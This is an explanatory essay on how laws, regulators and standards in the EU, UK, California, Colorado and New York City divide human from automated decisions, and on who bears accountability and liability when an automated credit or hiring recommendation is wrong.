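# Who decides and who is liable: how laws, vendors and standards divide human from automated decisions

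## Decision rights, accountability and liability

An automated recommendation is a score, ranking, classification or proposed action that software gives to a person or another system. Lenders use them to decide whether to grant credit, employers to choose whom to interview, and hospitals to decide which patient to see first. Often a person approves the recommendation before it takes effect. If the recommendation was wrong, it can be hard to say who made the decision and who, if anyone, is liable for the harm. Legislators, courts, software vendors and standards bodies have written definitions that lead to different answers.

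Suppose a lender licenses credit-scoring software from another company. The software mistakenly matches an applicant to a stranger's unpaid debts, gives the applicant a low score and recommends "decline". An employee who has the authority to approve the loan anyway looks at the screen and clicks "decline". The employee made the refusal final, but contributed no judgment beyond the score and would have clicked "approve" if the score had been higher. Arguably, then, the lender's managers made the decision months earlier, when they chose the software and the cut-off. Whether the refusal legally counts as an automated decision is a separate question, because statutes differ on how much human involvement takes a decision out of that category.

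### From recommendation to effect

Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that an AI-assisted decision usually results from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions rather than a single choice. Different organisations, they add, often control different links in that chain.

The developer (the "provider" in EU legislation) builds the system or puts it on the market. Usually the developer is also the vendor, the company that sells or licenses the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own decisions, here the lender. The reviewer examines the system's recommendation. Human review requires the authority to change the outcome, so a clerk who can only pass the result along does not perform it. The affected person typically has no contract with the developer and may not know that the developer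 exists.

A decision moves from recommendation to approval to effect. In lending, the software produces a score, a reviewer accepts or overrides it, and the lender's refusal leaves the applicant without a loan or with a more expensive one from elsewhere. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work. A reviewer can misread a correct score, or accept a wrong one because nothing on the screen gives a reason to doubt it. Jankov and Piernot add that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version or thresholds behind a particular result. Without those records, a lender may be unable to tell which step failed.

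### Three parties to one refusal

A decision right is the authority, from law, contract or an organisation, to make a certain kind of decision. Accountability is the duty to answer for a decision and accept its consequences, whether or not anyone owes damages. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or a penalty for harm or a breach of law.

In a British bank, decision rights, accountability and liability for a loan decision can rest with three different parties. Lending staff hold the decision right, because the bank's internal rules let them approve or refuse loans up to some amount. Accountability may lie with an executive who never saw the application, because under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named senior managers answer to the financial regulators for the parts of the business they run. Liability normally falls on the bank, which pays any damages a court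 awards the applicant.

How much a senior manager must do to answer for an AI system is unsettled. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* records the FCA's position that firms must establish clear lines of accountability for harmful or unfair outcomes. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gave examples of good and poor practice. The following month Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

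Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, quotes a 1979 IBM training manual, which says that "a computer must never make a management decision" because nobody can hold it accountable. That reasoning holds only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Companies routinely separate the two roles, as the bank does with its lending staff, and some financial regulators seem to accept the same separation for software. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, put more weight on overall accountability than on a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in an AI system's individual decisions.

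*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes MyCity, a New York City chatbot that wrongly told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that instruction into its code, but Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center would still hold the city responsible. They propose sorting AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them. MyCity had an obvious owner, but accountability is harder to assign when a system has many part-owners. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, thinks that when accountability is shared, often nobody is accountable.

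### Where the term comes from

Economists used decision rights to explain how large organisations survive when the people who decide do not own the business. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split the decision process into four steps:

- initiation, in which someone makes a proposal;
- ratification, in which someone chooses which proposals go ahead;
- implementation, in which someone carries out the choice;
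- monitoring, in which someone measures how the decision-makers performed and rewards them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen grouped the initiation and implementation of decisions as "decision management", and their ratification and monitoring as "decision control". Managers who do not bear the financial effects of their proposals may propose what suits themselves. Fama and Jensen hypothesized that large corporations, professional partnerships, financial mutuals and non-profits limit this problem by separating management from control, so that no individual has exclusive rights to both over the same decision. In a small firm, where one or two people have all the relevant knowledge, it is more efficient to let them both manage and control decisions and to make them the owners, so that they pay for their own mistakes.

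The refused loan fits the scheme fairly well. The software generates the proposal, the employee ratifies it, the lender's back office carries it out and, ideally, a risk team monitors the results. But the scheme is meant to protect "residual claimants", the people who keep whatever is left after the firm has met its promised payments. In a bank those are the shareholders. A lender's controls can serve its shareholders well while regularly turning away good borrowers, and under the theory that is a failure only if it costs the shareholders money.

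A later critique, *Owners vs executives and decisions vs control*, objects that "decision management" and "decision control" are undefined, and that people can control the implementation and outcomes of plans but not decisions. The first objection seems unfair, since Fama and Jensen list what each term covers. The second matters more for the loan, because whether the employee made the decision depends on whether ratifying a proposal counts as deciding or only as checking a decision someone else has already made.

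Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action". An organisation has to settle who should hold each right (the rights assignment problem) and how to make self-interested holders use their rights for the organisation's purposes (the control problem). On assignment, Jensen and Meckling advise bringing the right and the relevant knowledge together, either by moving the knowledge to the decision-maker or by moving the right to whoever has the knowledge. In their account, knowledge is transferred only if the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so buying a physics book does not transfer physics to the buyer. By that standard, a credit score on a screen transfers rather little knowledge. The employee who sees it has the right to refuse the loan, but most of the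 knowledge about how the score was produced stays with the developer.

Peter Weill and Jeanne Ross of MIT brought decision rights into the management of information technology. Their 2004 book, quoted in O'Reilly's *IT Governance Approaches*, defines IT governance as specifying who holds which decision rights and who is accountable for them, so that people use IT in the ways the organisation wants. *Don't Just Lead, Govern* (Weill, 2004) distinguishes who makes a type of decision (a decision right), who contributes to it (an input right), and how the organisation holds each of them accountable. Governance determines who makes a particular decision, while making it is management. For example, a chief financial officer designs the rules on who may sign cheques but does not sign every one.

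Weill's evidence came from a survey of 256 enterprises in 23 countries. Among firms with the same strategy, those with above-average IT governance had profits more than 20% higher than those with poor governance. This is a correlation, and the chief information officers who answered the survey rated their own governance. The distinction between input and decision is useful regardless of the profit figure. In the loan case, the scoring software formally supplies an input and the employee decides, but the dispute is about whether that is what happened.

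### MIT's decision matrix for AI

Weill also co-wrote *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) that is the most direct recent application of these ideas to AI. The briefing draws on about thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. Its running example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company with more than fifty AI agents (systems that can plan and carry out multistep tasks with little human involvement). Software vendors also use the term "decision rights" in their policies, but in their own ways.

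MIT CISR's matrix sorts decisions into four types by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity depends on how clearly data determines the answer. Risk depends on how bad the consequences of a wrong answer are and, in part, on how hard they are to reverse. MIT CISR also breaks each decision into three activities. Framing means defining the problem, constraints and criteria for success. Acting means gathering information, weighing options, authorising a choice and executing it. Learning means monitoring outcomes, ensuring that someone answers for them, and updating the system.

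| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Frame | Act | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | People codify it in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | People set risk tolerance and guardrails | AI, while people monitor and handle exceptions | A human risk owner with authority to change the system |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI together | AI, while people monitor | The people or teams who use the AI |
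| Strategic | High | High | Human executive sponsors | People, with AI in support | Human executive sponsors |

The second row is surprising because, even when stakes are high, MIT CISR puts the human effort into setting limits beforehand and handling exceptions rather than approving every decision. At One NZ, agents can upgrade a customer's plan or open a support ticket within guardrails, and the company judged that a human reply to every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. Its leaders set one absolute constraint, that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, and they use it to decide which interactions need a person. One NZ also requires every agent to have a named business owner who is accountable for its outcomes before it is deployed. For an agent that reconciles financial accounts, the owner was the chief financial officer, and a finance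 leader in the AI team looked after it from day to day.

The briefing is thin evidence because the interviewees were executives, One NZ approved some of the material about itself, and the claim that companies which get this right will move faster is a prediction. The risk dimension is also a problem because MIT CISR describes it in terms of financial, operational or reputational impact, which mostly means losses to the company. If a lender trusts its credit score, the ambiguity of a loan decision is low. Wrongly refusing an applicant costs the lender one customer's interest payments, so risk looks low too, and under the matrix the decision should be automated. In Bonderud's article, Pearce similarly calls credit decisions relatively low-stakes, and the worst case he considers is a borrower who defaults. The same loan becomes a consequential decision only when the lender expects wrongful refusals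 to lead to damages, fines or bad publicity. How a company allocates decision rights therefore depends partly on liability law.

### Routes to compensation

Contracts usually settle how the developer and the deployer divide a loss between themselves. An affected person who is not a party to those contracts needs some other legal basis for a claim, and four are common:

- Negligence: a party that had a duty to take care, fell short of it and so caused a loss must compensate for the loss.
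- Responsibility for an agent's acts: a person or company answers for wrongs that someone else, such as an employee, commits while acting on its behalf.
- Discrimination law: an organisation must not treat people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, nor, in many legal systems, apply a neutral-looking criterion that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage.
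- Product liability: the maker of a defective product must compensate for harm that the defect causes, often without proof of carelessness.

The fullest treatment of AI liability under English law is a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the statement is not binding. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce expects careless users of AI to be liable for foreseeable harm, and thinks that developers of narrow, task-specific applications may often owe a duty of care. Credit scoring is among the narrowest of these applications. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the Taskforce also concluded that the more a system can do without human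 input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does when operating that way. It seems to follow that an employee's click shifts some of the liability risk from the developer to the lender. Applicants who sue for negligence also face the problem that courts are less willing to compensate purely financial losses than injuries or property damage.

"Agent" in the second route is a legal term for someone who acts for another, not an AI agent. The Taskforce holds that AI has no legal personality, so no one can be vicariously liable for the software's own conduct, but an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the software negligently (SCL summarises both points). A lender that removed the reviewer would therefore close this route, though its other duties would remain. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives the Taskforce's example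 of a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool. The trust owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate, and it cannot escape liability by blaming a defect on the developer.

Product liability would probably not help the applicant in England. Strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 typically covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product, which excludes most standalone software. The Law Commission is reviewing the rules.

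Breach of a regulatory duty and liability for damages are separate questions that require different proof, and only damages go to the applicant, since fines are paid to the state. A regulator can often fine a lender for failing to give applicants a required notice, even if every score was right and nobody lost anything. A lender can also file every document the regulator asks for and still have to compensate someone harmed by its carelessness. Some statutes let individuals sue over a breach, but the claimant generally still has to show that the breach caused the harm. If the law required human review and the lender skipped it, the regulator could act on the omission alone, but an applicant seeking compensation for the lost loan would usually need to show that a reviewer would have noticed the stranger's debts and approved the loan.

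## When a recommendation counts as an automated decision

A company that makes an automated decision usually has to tell the affected person that software was involved, and often has to explain the result and let the person contest it. These duties do not apply to decisions outside the legal definition. If software refuses a loan and no employee takes part, the refusal is automated under every definition. The definitions differ on whether a refusal is still automated when an employee sees a low score and clicks "decline".

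### Five thresholds

The oldest of the tests is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. European data protection authorities still count a decision as solely automated if a person only passes on the software's output, so a lender can't avoid the article by having an employee click a button. But if the employee weighs the credit score against payslips and bank statements, a loan refusal is no longer solely automated, even if the score mattered most.

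The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision depended on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's reliability or finances. EU authorities had to infer the requirement for meaningful involvement, but it is now in the UK statute, so a British lender cannot rely on an employee merely clicking to approve the result. The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Most are lawful if the company informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

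California regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) under its consumer privacy law. *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains the California Privacy Protection Agency's replies to public comments, describes ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The rules define substantial replacement as using the output to make a decision without human involvement, and they list what a reviewer must do for the involvement to count. Despite the word "substantially", this definition doesn't depend on how much the output influenced the decision, so a lender whose reviewers analyse every file properly and then agree with the software 99 times in 100 seems to fall outside the rules.

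Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* has a wider test. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that a company uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a person's access to a job, a home, a loan or insurance. A decision can qualify even if a human reviewer is fully involved.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers only hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed this wording by rule, though it sounds as broad as Colorado's test. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview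 40% and experience 20% is therefore outside the law, but it would be covered if it gave the score 41% and the interview 39%.

The table applies each test to two versions of a refusal. In one, the employee follows the recommendation without examining it. In the other, the employee has the authority to disagree and weighs the recommendation with other evidence.

| Law | Words of the test | Does it apply if the employee just follows the recommendation? | Does it apply if the employee weighs other evidence? |
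|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Yes | Not to the refusal, but perhaps to the score itself |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "no meaningful human involvement" | Yes | No |
| California: ADMT rules | "replace" or "substantially replace" | Yes | No, if the review meets the rules' conditions |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | Yes | Yes, if the recommendation affects the outcome |
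| New York City: Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" | Yes, in hiring and promotion | Only if the recommendation outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions |

A lender in Britain or California can exempt its refusals from these rules by paying for real human review, but a lender in Colorado would have to stop using the score or make its role in the decision trivial.

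### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the company involved, complicates the entry for the EU. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies banks and other businesses with scores that estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. To calculate a score, it puts the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in the group have.

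A lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors went into the score or how much each counted. It added that it only sent information to its contractual partners, and that they made the actual decisions.

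The GDPR guarantees people subject to automated decisions "meaningful information about the logic involved". If SCHUFA was right about who decided, it did not owe OQ this fuller explanation. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22.

The Court of Justice divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The court noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" and that its preamble uses the word to include measures that affect people, and concluded that the term was broad enough to cover a credit score. It found the second condition met in one paragraph, noting that scoring was plainly a form of profiling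 and that the question from Wiesbaden already described it as automated.

The third condition depended on what banks did with the scores. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The Court of Justice accepted this finding, as it normally does with a national court's findings of fact, and the judgment contains no refusal rates or other data to support it. The Court of Justice held that the score significantly affected people because it played a determining role in whether they got credit.

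SCHUFA's defence assumed that the bank's refusal was the only decision. The court treated the score itself as a decision. The score was produced before any bank employee was involved, so nothing the employee did later could make its production less automated. The court ruled that an agency's automated scoring is an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person.

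The court also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA would know how the score worked but have no duty to explain it, while the bank might have the duty but generally lack the information. This is a strong reason to make SCHUFA explain its scores, but a weaker reason to conclude that it made the decision, because each bank sets its own lending policy and one willing to take more risk could lend to a person with the same score. The court could not easily require the explanation without treating the score as a decision, since the GDPR guarantees an explanation only where there is an automated decision.

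As a result, duties that had seemed to belong to the bank, if to anyone, now fell on the maker of the score. Article 22 prohibits an automated decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. SCHUFA needed one of those exceptions for the scoring itself. The Wiesbaden court thought the only German provision that might authorise it was Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, but doubted that this was sufficient, because the paragraph regulates the use of scores and not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court. OQ's case was about data access and erasure, so the ruling did not give her a loan or damages.

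The bank's refusal could be a second automated decision. The court mentioned this possibility but did not rule on it.

The court also left unclear how strongly a bank must draw on a score for producing that score to count as a decision. It referred to drawing "strongly" on the score, to the score's "determining role" and to refusal "in almost all cases", but did not explain whether these mean the same thing. A score that leads to refusal 95% of the time presumably qualifies, but one that does so 60% of the time might not. The finding from Wiesbaden also covered only low scores. If a good score only moves the applicant to the next stage, it is hard to say whether producing it was a decision.

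The test also makes the agency's duties depend on what its customers do. The same score could count as an automated decision if the bank receiving it nearly always follows it, but only as an input if the bank often does not. The agency would have to find out how each customer uses its scores, or treat them all as decisions to be safe.

The ruling may be less useful against companies that sell software. SCHUFA calculated its scores itself, from data it held, and sent them to separate businesses. The lender in the refused-loan example runs licensed software on its own applicants. If the developer never handles their data, it is probably not a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how to process personal data, so Article 22 would place no duties on it. The lender produces both the score and the refusal. It is an open question whether its internal score can count as a separate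 decision, in which case careful review by its own staff would come too late. The court's concern about a gap arose in a case with three parties, but its broad reading of "decision" does not require three.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and privacy laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. Article 22 now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, which the Court of Justice reads as a prohibition with three exceptions. The Commission wanted to state instead that such decisions are allowed, but only in those three cases, a change that by itself would probably have had little effect.

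The change to the contract exception mattered more. A lender that relies on this exception must show that an automated decision is necessary for the contract, and an obvious objection is that an employee could have read the application. Under the Commission's wording, an automated decision could be necessary even if a person could have made it. The recital, an explanatory passage in the preamble, added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. The Commission kept the word "solely", so the same decisions would have counted as automated, but companies would have found them easier to justify and would have had less reason to add a human reviewer.

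The Commission presented all this as a matter of legal certainty, but EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, saw it as weakening the law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* records that the Council, which represents member states' governments, deleted both the amendment and the recital from its first compromise text in February 2026. EDRi welcomed the deletion and advised negotiators to "reject any reopening" of the article. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the omnibus had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction, but its complaint was about the Council's broader retreat from simplifying the GDPR.

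The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt had failed. White's summary of that position, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents, and mentions no change to Article 22. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February. Negotiations between the two cannot start until it does. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), so the Commission's version of Article 22 could still come back. Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing article and the SCHUFA ruling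 apply.

### California's retreat from "facilitate"

The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed a much wider definition than the one it adopted. Its 2023 drafts covered technology that a business used to "facilitate" human decision-making, which could have included most software an employee consults. In the version the agency put out for formal comment in 2024, the technology had to "substantially facilitate" the decision, meaning that a person used its output as a key factor. The draft gave the example of a score that a reviewer treats as a primary factor. In 2025 the agency dropped "facilitate" and changed the wording to "substantially replace".

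For the refused loan, the middle version was roughly as broad as Colorado's current test. A conscientious employee who gave the score a lot of weight would have been using ADMT under that version, but is not under the final one if the review meets the agency's conditions. Businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions, which include lending and hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

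Many commenters welcomed the new wording, but some thought it still went too far. One argued that the agency had no power to regulate tools that merely "substantially replace" human decision-making, and should regulate only fully automated systems. Another objected to regulating any tool that leaves a person involved. On this view, a decision an employee makes with the help of software is a human decision, and a privacy agency should not regulate it.

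The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that the statute required it to make rules on businesses' use of "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT) and did not limit them to "solely" automated decisions. That reading seems right. But the agency chose not to use much of this power, and said it was now targeting ADMT used without human involvement, which it considered the higher-risk use.

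The rules exempt a list of ordinary tools, including calculators, but only if the business does not use them to replace human decision-making. Some commenters asked the agency to drop that condition, arguing that a decision based solely on a calculator, "while perhaps not advisable", should be out of scope. The agency refused because businesses could then avoid the rules by using an exempt tool to make a significant decision.

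Other commenters thought the retreat had gone much too far. They argued that people over-rely on automated systems, that reviewers often lack the expertise or time to check the output, and that a business could now avoid the rules with "glancing" human involvement. Several warned that companies would "self-certify" that the rules did not apply to them, and said employers had already done this under New York City's law. The agency replied that its definition was a clear, "performance-based" standard and that a business using ADMT could not self-certify out of coverage because that would break the law.

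This answer is correct but doesn't meet the objection. Misclassifying a system may well be illegal, but the agency still has to notice the mistake. A business that decides its reviewers are sufficiently involved gives no ADMT notice, offers no opt-out and may file no risk assessment for that use, so the agency has little to alert it.

The agency also described its approach as consistent with those of the EU and Colorado, but both comparisons are hard to accept. In the EU, SCHUFA's scoring can be an automated decision whatever the bank's employee does afterwards, and Colorado's legislature has never made the absence of human involvement the test for one.

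### Colorado's two-part test

Colorado's definition of "materially influence" sets two conditions, and a use of ADMT must meet both. First, the output must be "a non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one. Second, it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully changing how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

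The second limb is ambiguous. Suppose an employee reads a loan application, sees that the applicant has no income, and would refuse it with or without the software's recommendation to decline. On a causal reading, the recommendation did not affect the outcome. But the statute lists recommending as one of the ways an output affects an outcome, so arguably it is enough that the employee took the recommendation into account. The causal reading would be difficult to enforce, because nobody can observe what the employee would have done without the software.

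The Colorado General Assembly also excluded tools that summarise, organise or present information for a person, unless they produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. This boundary could become important as lenders and employers use language models to condense long files, because a summary that leaves out an applicant's recent pay rise may do as much damage as a low score. The legislature separately excluded some general-purpose chatbots, depending partly on the vendor's acceptable-use policy.

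The 2026 Act replaces one that Colorado passed in 2024, which covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it could alter the outcome. The new test is narrower in that it requires an actual effect, but it covers outputs from computation generally, not only from AI, with exceptions for things like calculators and simple spreadsheets.

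The consequences of meeting the test have changed more than the test itself. Under the 2024 Act, developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and deployers also had to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments. The new Act relies mainly on documentation, notices and individual rights. A lender must tell applicants that it uses covered ADMT and, within 30 days of refusing a loan, describe the software's role. Lenders can combine these disclosures with the notices that federal credit law already requires.

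The refused applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data. They can also ask to have a person reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the software matched the applicant to a stranger's debts, the right to correct data may be the most useful part of the Act. That right does not extend to scores or predictions, so the applicant could use it to have the debts removed but not to demand a different score.

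Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the Act gives individuals no new right to sue over them. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year of the work, assuming it would take an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. The Act also deals with how developers and deployers divide fault and with some indemnities in their contracts.

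The Act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. By that date the attorney general must adopt rules on the explanations that follow a refusal and on the rights to correction and review, after taking written comments and holding at least one public hearing. The attorney general may also adopt rules on the meaning of "materially influence", which could include presumptions, examples and objective indicators. Any of these would help in classifying cases like that of the employee who would have refused the loan anyway. Without such rules, companies will have to apply the two parts of the definition as written.

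x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 Act in federal court. When a legislature replaces a statute, a suit against the old version usually loses its point, unless the plaintiff redirects it at the new one.

### New York's record of self-assessment

Companies first decide for themselves whether any of these laws covers them. Under New York City's law, an employer that uses a covered hiring tool must obtain an independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. But if an employer concludes that its tool does not "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, it does none of this and does not have to publish its reasons.

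In the law's first year, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as job applicants would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Among 391 employers, the students found 18 that had posted audit reports and 13 that had posted notices. The study could not establish whether employers that posted nothing were breaking the law, because they might not use such a tool or might give it too little weight for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues called this condition "null compliance". Job applicants are no better able than the students to tell which explanation is true.

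Nearly all the audits that employers did publish reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and regulators often treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues thought the high ratios might reflect employers' discretion to decide whether the law covered them. An employer that received a bad audit had a reason to reconsider whether it was covered.

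A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), examined how the city had enforced the law up to mid-2025. The responsible department relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the state's auditors examined the same companies, they found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The gap suggests that some of the non-disclosure in the earlier study was unlawful, though confirming a violation would require knowing how much weight the employer gave its tool. The auditors also tested the complaints route by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the department.

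## What a human reviewer must do for a decision to count as human

In the UK and California, a decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions only if a person took a real part in it, and companies mostly judge for themselves whether that happened. An outsider can check their judgment only by looking at the separate parts of a review. Six parts recur in the legal tests: the reviewer has authority to change the outcome, knows what the system's output means, looks at other evidence, has training, has enough time, and does not follow the output by default. None of the main tests in California, Colorado, the UK or the EU spells out all six.

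### Review before, review after and oversight by design

Legislators and regulators use similar phrases for three different functions.

A law on automated decisions may not apply if a person reviews the decision before it takes effect, for example if a lender's employee weighs the credit score against the applicant's payslips. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this "human involvement".

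Human review after a complaint is a remedy for a decision already made, as when software has refused a loan and the applicant asks for a person to look again. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this "human intervention" and warns companies not to confuse it with human involvement in the original decision. People have a right to human intervention only after a solely automated decision, so a British lender whose staff genuinely review every application does not have to offer it. Companies that make solely automated decisions must respond to a request within a month, or within three if it is complex.

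Colorado's "meaningful human review" is a remedy that people can request after an adverse outcome, unlike the UK's "meaningful human involvement". California uses human review both to determine whether its rules apply and as a remedy. Human involvement before a decision is made takes it outside the rules, while a business that uses automated decision-making technology must generally let people either opt out or appeal to someone who can overturn the result. There are exceptions, including for some hiring tools (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

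Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include most credit-scoring and recruitment software, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Human oversight, however close, does not exempt a system from the high-risk rules.

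### What each test requires

Zweifel-Keegan divides California's definition of human involvement into three parts. Reviewers must understand the output well enough to use it, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and be free to decide differently based on what they find.

The Colorado General Assembly set more requirements for the reviewer. The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, must consider "relevant, available primary evidence", and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input data and the principal factors behind the output. Developers do not have to disclose source code or other trade secrets, but they must give deployers instructions for human review where it applies.

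The UK's statutory test, in force since 5 February 2026 according to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, consists of little more than the phrase "meaningful human involvement". The ICO set out what it takes the phrase to mean in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the assessment can still affect the outcome;
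- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement.

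The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance on automated decisions closed in May, but the ICO still described the guidance as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November. It plans to use the guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether a given arrangement counts as meaningful human involvement.

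The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has older guidance against token review. According to a 2019 ICO blog post summarising the EDPB's position and its own, reviewers must not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation, must weigh and interpret it, and must have the "authority and competence" to go against it.

| Part of review | California: human involvement | Colorado: meaningful human review | UK: draft guidance on involvement | EU: data protection authorities | EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
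|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge of what the output means | Yes | Access to enough information to understand it | Yes | Yes, as part of competence | Yes |
| Other evidence | Any other relevant information | Primary evidence, if relevant and available | The data and factors behind the decision | All relevant data | Not stated |
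| Training | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Time | Not in the rule, but the agency reads it in | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Not following the output by default | Implied by the duty to analyse | Yes | Implied, since involvement must be active | Yes, no routine application | The reviewer must be able to stay aware of automation bias |

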